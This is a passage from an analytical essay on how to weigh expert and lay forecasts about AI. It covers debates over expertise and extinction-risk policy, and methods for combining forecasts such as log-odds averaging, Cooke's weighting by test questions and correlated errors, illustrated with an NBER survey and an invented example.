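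Critics can also change which experts they require whenever someone meets their demand. Alexander recalls that when he became interested in the dangers of AI, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in them. Over the next few years, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and hundreds of academics and investors said they were concerned. Critics then said that these people weren't AI researchers, and that AI researchers weren't worried.

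In 2015 Alexander published a list of prominent AI researchers who were worried about AI or expected it to become superhuman fairly soon, including Stuart Russell, Richard Sutton and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. One reader replied that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to study it, just as optimists about life on Mars are more likely to study Mars. Alexander answered that it is fine to reject AI researchers as biased, but that someone who also rejects everyone else as ignorant has "successfully ruled out ever trusting anyone".

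Another reader objected that both groups could be untrustworthy, each for its own reason, and he is right that this is not a contradiction. But bias and ignorance make an opinion less reliable, rarely worthless, and they also apply to people on the other side. The articles Alexander was answering relied on AI researchers such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng to show that there was nothing to fear. A reader who dismisses AI researchers as biased can't consistently rely on them for reassurance.

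Alexander picked the people on his list because of their views, so the list disproves the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, but it can't show how many were. The articles that quoted LeCun and Ng have the same problem. It would be fairer to decide who counts as an expert before finding out what they think, as in the surveys of conference authors.

### Karnofsky's case against waiting

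Holden Karnofsky sympathizes with much of the skeptics' position. In *AI Timelines*, he imagines a skeptic who finds the subject too wild, doesn't trust herself to judge the arguments, and worries that the few people who discuss them are too much alike. The subject seems to her like a story that smart people tell themselves about their place in history. She wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

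Karnofsky agrees that the discussion is too small and insular, but one of his three reasons not to wait is that there may not be time. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and a new academic field can take decades to mature. He compares the situation to one in which greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science didn't exist yet, when it would be a bad idea to do nothing until the field existed.

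His next reason is that publishing an argument is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. He and his colleagues first tried discussing their ideas with AI researchers and economists, but the ideas were too vague for anyone to refute, so they wrote detailed reports that specialists then reviewed. If the best critics find the subject too silly to bother with, he thinks the way to get their attention is to make the idea better known. He also asks how any true idea could become accepted if everyone ignored ideas that didn't already have a consensus.

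Finally, Karnofsky suggests asking when your standard of evidence would fail, and whether those are the cases where you would most want it to work. He would rather run some risk of fooling himself than always wait for a consensus, because someone who always waits will never be among the first to notice an emergency.

The case for publishing seems the strongest of the three, because publishing would be good advice even if Karnofsky were wrong about AI. The other two would also support acting on many false alarms. Anyone who predicts a disaster can say there is no time to wait, and nobody can respond to every such prediction. Karnofsky limits his advice to people who have looked into the matter as far as they reasonably can and have found no flaw except the lack of a consensus. But this leaves out most people, who can't investigate it.

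Some early speculation turned out to be useful. Alexander quotes an interview from before 2015 in which Legg said he expected a boom in AI around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress. There was no expert consensus on this, and someone who waited for one would have missed a good forecast. But Legg's forecast is easy to pick out in hindsight, and others on Alexander's list may have been badly wrong.

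### What governments may do with speculation

Narayanan and Kapoor think speculation about AI and extinction is a legitimate academic activity and may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object to basing burdensome public policy on it. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing their AI models openly has to give those who lose by it a reason beyond a forecaster's 10% estimate of the risk.

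Narayanan and Kapoor particularly worry about policymakers who multiply a made-up probability by an enormous loss. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any restriction on AI. A 0.01% chance means 800,000. Policymakers might choose very different policies depending on which probability they believed, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no method supports either. They would accept weaker evidence for cheaper policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

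Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who call for restrictions. Those people have to answer the concern that their estimates are too high, while Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility that estimates are too low, because nobody uses low estimates to argue for restricting anyone's freedom. This makes sense if government restrictions can wrong only the people they restrict and nobody else can be wronged, but AI companies may also be endangering everyone else, and a reasonable person can reject the belief that the danger is negligible. Governments often make companies show that a product is safe before they sell it, as with new medicines.

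Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. A reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also do more good than harm if the risk is high. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, even though they say nobody can make reliable forecasts about it.

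Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, made a similar point in her reply. She argues that everyone has some model of what AI will do, and that putting numbers on it makes it easier to discuss. For example, someone who thinks restrictions would increase the risk can say by how much. Words such as "negligible" don't help, because people understand them very differently. She also thinks forecasts help people notice change. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in December 2021. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that said it wouldn't happen.

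That example doesn't help much with extinction, since there was constant news about Ukraine and the question was settled within weeks. Hickman's case is better for events that might come before a catastrophe. She imagines two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. Both would be more worried if AI helped someone carry out a cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand if it happened.

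These numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, is already one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk Hickman's imaginary skeptic started with. The mistake helps Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the skeptic had only said that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would make her "more concerned".

But Hickman doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. Putting a number on a belief can make it clearer without giving anyone a reason to share it, and they asked what a government could say to citizens who don't share it. She is right, though, that a government also relies on a judgment about the risk when it does nothing, and it should be able to explain that judgment too.

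### No benefit of the doubt

Armstrong and Sotala say that anyone may speculate. They accept that non-experts can come up with good models, convincing dates and interesting scenarios. When an expert's argument has a weak premise or a missing step, we may assume that she knows something that would repair it. But we have no reason to assume this about a non-expert, so we should judge their argument only on what it contains.

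If no one is an expert on a question, no one gets the benefit of the doubt on it. People may still speculate, since they have to plan for the future whether or not anyone is qualified to predict it. How much trust a person deserves also depends on the claim. A researcher who measures AI systems for a living deserves some trust when she says, without a full explanation, that a benchmark score looks too good to be true. But if she says that AI will have replaced most office workers by 2040, readers should ask for every step of her reasoning, just as they should if her neighbor says that it won't.

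## How to combine forecasts that rest on different reasons

Several forecasts of AI's impact may seem credible and still conflict. Picking one ignores what the other forecasters know. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's. But different ways of combining forecasts can give very different answers, and all of them work less well when the forecasters got their reasons from the same sources.

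### Medians, averages and log-odds

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 30%. The median is 10% and the average is 13.7%. Another method is to average the log-odds. If the n forecasts are p₁ to pₙ, their average log-odds are

L = [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))] / n,

and the combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which is 7.3% in this example.

The methods differ most when someone gives an extreme forecast. If the most skeptical person says 0.01% instead of 1%, the median stays at 10% and the average barely moves, to 13.3%, but the log-odds result falls to 1.7%. This sensitivity is an advantage if she knows something that almost rules the event out, but a serious weakness if she is just overconfident. A single forecast of 0%, like Jensen Huang's for an AI doomsday, would make the log-odds result 0% whatever everyone else thought.

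*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. But if exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%, which is the ordinary average. Averaging log odds makes more sense when each expert has part of the truth.

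On real questions, the log-odds method has usually done a little better. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested it in 2014 on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and it beat both the median and the ordinary average. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the method, and improved the scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122 respectively. So for forecasts about AI, how recent they are probably matters more than the formula used to combine them.

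Satopää and colleagues got even better results by pushing the combined forecast further from 50%. This can help when forecasters have different evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence that doubles the odds, both will forecast 67%, and any average of their forecasts will also be 67%. But someone who had both pieces would have odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If they had found the same piece, 67% would be right. On the Metaculus questions, pushing the combined forecast strongly away from 50% made the logarithmic score worse.

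### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who taught at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts by testing them. Alongside the questions that matter, each expert answers about ten questions from the same field whose answers the organizers know or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. As Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain, an expert's weight is then proportional to

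statistical accuracy × informativeness,

or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert whose 90% ranges miss three of ten answers may have been unlucky, because a calibrated expert would miss three or more about 7% of the time. The chance of missing seven or more is about one in 110,000. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise an expert could score well by giving ranges wide enough to include almost any answer.

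In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi collected 49 studies that used the method on subjects such as ice sheets and food poisoning, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They calculated the weights from about 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, mainly because its ranges were narrower. Equal weights did slightly better on statistical accuracy alone.

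How the organizers combine the answers matters too. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Cooke's method averages the probabilities instead, so the result covers both ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to the true number, 200.

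Across the studies, averaging the experts' medians produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted distributions. Using the weighted distributions instead therefore reduced error by 39%, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. Most of this reduction came from combining whole distributions, since averaging the medians produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights. The weights reduced errors by only about another 12%.

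Cooke invented the method he was testing, and independent tests on older studies had mixed results. Robert Clemen found that the weights beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests, which left out one question at a time, were biased against the weights. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts could get all the weight or none, depending on which 13 questions the researchers used.

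The experts' differences in skill seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers between the experts in each study to see how much their scores would vary by luck alone. The real panel's average accuracy was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck. But Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status.

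Test questions about next year's AI benchmark scores or company revenues are easy to write, and more people should have to answer them before advising governments. But weighting forecasters by their answers to those questions is useful for predictions about 2050 only to the extent that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term forecasting.

Even without test questions, organizers can ask for ranges. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' single-number forecasts are sometimes so far off that averaging more of them makes the result worse, while adding experts helps when they give probability distributions. When people forecast the date of human-level AI, one person who answers "the year 5000" can move the average of a hundred people by 30 years. The median avoids that problem, but it discards how unsure each person was.

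### Why not just count heads

As with Goldman's guru and his followers, ten experts who expect mass unemployment add little to one if they would all make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m independent forecasters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated forecasters are worth

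m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, the same formula that applies to related benchmark questions. If r is 0.6, ten experts count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. A hundred such experts count as less than 1.7.

Adding one person whose errors are unrelated to those of the ten therefore improves the combined forecast more than adding another ninety colleagues. With the best weights, she raises the effective number of forecasters from about 1.6 to 2.6. Those weights give her forecast 39% of the total, compared with 9% if all eleven forecasts were weighted equally.

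Forecasters' errors become correlated when they use the same data or arguments. Many people who forecast AI progress extend METR's chart, so if its tasks are unrepresentative, their forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction. LEAP panelists all saw the same starting figure for AI use at work, which was probably too low, and surveying more panelists wouldn't have corrected it. We rarely know how strongly forecasters' errors are correlated, but a reader can ask where each forecaster's main reason came from and count people who rely on the same report as little more than one person.

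Averaging also can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If the forecasts are too high or too low by b on average, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

and more forecasters reduce only the last term. Suppose forecasters tend to put a milestone ten years too late, and their individual errors around that are independent, with a standard deviation of 15 years. One forecaster will typically be wrong by about 18 years and the average of a hundred by about ten. Adding a thousand more won't get it below ten.

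In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to combined estimates of extinction risk. They suspect the estimates are too high because of who chooses to study AI and because forecasters overlap with communities that worry about it.

Averaging forecasts can remove errors that forecasters don't share, but it can't remove a bias they have in common. It is less clear which way that bias goes. Selection for enthusiasm about AI should make people overestimate progress, yet forecasters of nearly every kind have underestimated it on benchmarks, so lowering their forecasts to correct for enthusiasm would have made them worse. Including people with different backgrounds is a better safeguard than guessing the direction of the bias, as long as their biases differ.

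### Splitting a question by expertise

The methods so far treat everyone as answering the whole question, but most forecasters of AI's impact know only part of it. An alternative is to ask each person only about the part they know. Divide the possible levels of AI capability into groups that don't overlap and leave nothing out. Then

P(effect) = Σ P(level) × P(effect | level),

where the sum is over all the levels. Machine-learning researchers can estimate how likely each level is, and economists can estimate what would happen to jobs or growth at each one. Neither group has to guess about the other's subject. If adoption is the hard part, someone who knows the industry can estimate that separately.

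The main danger is that people imagine different things when they read the same description. If the researcher imagines an "advanced AI" that can run a company and the economist imagines one that can only write good emails, multiplying their numbers gives a meaningless result. The economist also has to assume that AI reaches the described level, which is hard for anyone who thinks that is impossible.

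### The NBER study of economic effects

The largest attempt to split the question this way is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), working paper 35046 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's, and forecast the US economy both overall and in each scenario. The scenarios described what AI could do, and participants judged how much people would adopt it.

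These are the groups' median forecasts:

| Group | Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049, if rapid | Share of adults in the labor force in 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

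The share of adults in the labor force was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and part of its fall comes from an aging population. Even if AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth at rates the United States has seen before, such as after the Second World War. Economists mostly explained this by slow adoption, pointing out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

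The economists' answers fit the formula well. On average they gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%, and their median growth forecasts for the three were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted sum is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%,

which matches their overall forecast.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the total variance in the economists' forecasts of GDP growth for 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounts for 78.7%, and their uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for another 4.9%. Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1%, and disagreement about AI progress for only 0.3%. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement within a scenario accounts for 39.7%, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%. These results suggest that economists disagree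 mainly about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI progress, contrary to economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about AI.

But the economists did disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect similar growth in each scenario. Suppose a machine-learning researcher convinced them that the chances were 10% for slow progress, 40% for moderate and 50% for rapid. If they kept their growth forecast for each scenario, their overall expected growth would rise only from 2.5% to 2.9%. But if they expected 10% growth under rapid progress, the same change in probabilities would raise it from 3.4% to 6.2%. So Cunningham could still be right about people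 who expect advanced AI to transform the economy.

Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may also be disagreement about AI itself. Two people can both accept the rapid scenario but imagine quite different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think participants' written reasons show it didn't happen much. Their calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two will happen as disagreement about effects. Combining them probably explains no more than about two of the 16 points, because the growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

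The sample is a bigger concern. About 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and the researchers suggest that this may have kept forecasts too close to history. Forecasters would share this error, so it wouldn't show up as disagreement.

### Three invented forecasters

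Suppose a reader wants to know whether the number of US office jobs will fall by at least 10% between the end of 2026 and the end of 2031, and three people give her different answers.

Nadia is a well-known professor of machine learning with no scored forecasts. She says 60%, and her only reason is that companies won't pay people for work that software does better. Owen is a superforecaster with an excellent record on economic and political questions and no training in AI. He says 5%, because such large falls are rare and firms change slowly. Ruth is a bookkeeper with no credentials in either subject and no forecasting record. She says 17% and has written twenty careful pages on which office tasks AI can do, how firms adopted earlier software, and what would change her mind.

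| Method | Weight on Nadia | Weight on Owen | Weight on Ruth | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | – | – | – | 17% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Log-odds, favoring credentials | 70% | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Log-odds, favoring track record | 15% | 70% | 15% | 10% |
| Log-odds, favoring reasons | 15% | 15% | 70% | 18% |
| Cooke's test questions | 0% | 67% | 33% | 9% |

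The last row is for a case in which Nadia's ranges missed seven of ten test answers and Owen's combined score was twice Ruth's. Favoring credentials gives a probability four times as high as favoring track record, so the choice of weights affects the result more here than the choice between the median and the log-odds method.

Suppose nine of Nadia's colleagues also say 60%. Counting all twelve people equally raises the log-odds forecast from 20% to 49%. But if the ten professors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the professors should together count as about 1.6 people, and the forecast rises only to 25%.

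The reader could learn more by asking all three to split the question:

| Forecaster | Chance that AI can do most office tasks by 2029 | Chance that office jobs fall by 10% if it can | Chance that they fall by 10% if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 80% | 74% | 4% |
| Owen | 17% | 20% | 2% |
| Ruth | 50% | 30% | 4% |

Nadia's training is relevant to the first column and Owen's record to the other two. Using each of them where they are strongest gives

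0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 16%.

This is close to Ruth's 17%, though she is much less sure about AI than Nadia and a little more worried about employers than Owen. A reader who has checked Ruth's twenty pages and found them sound shouldn't ignore her for lacking credentials, and might settle on a forecast between 15% and 20%.

The reader can also use the split to decide what to watch. If AI can do most office tasks by 2029, Owen's forecast rises to 20% and Nadia's to 74%. Nadia will have been right about the technology but not necessarily about employers, so the reader should then pay more attention to hiring figures than to benchmark scores.
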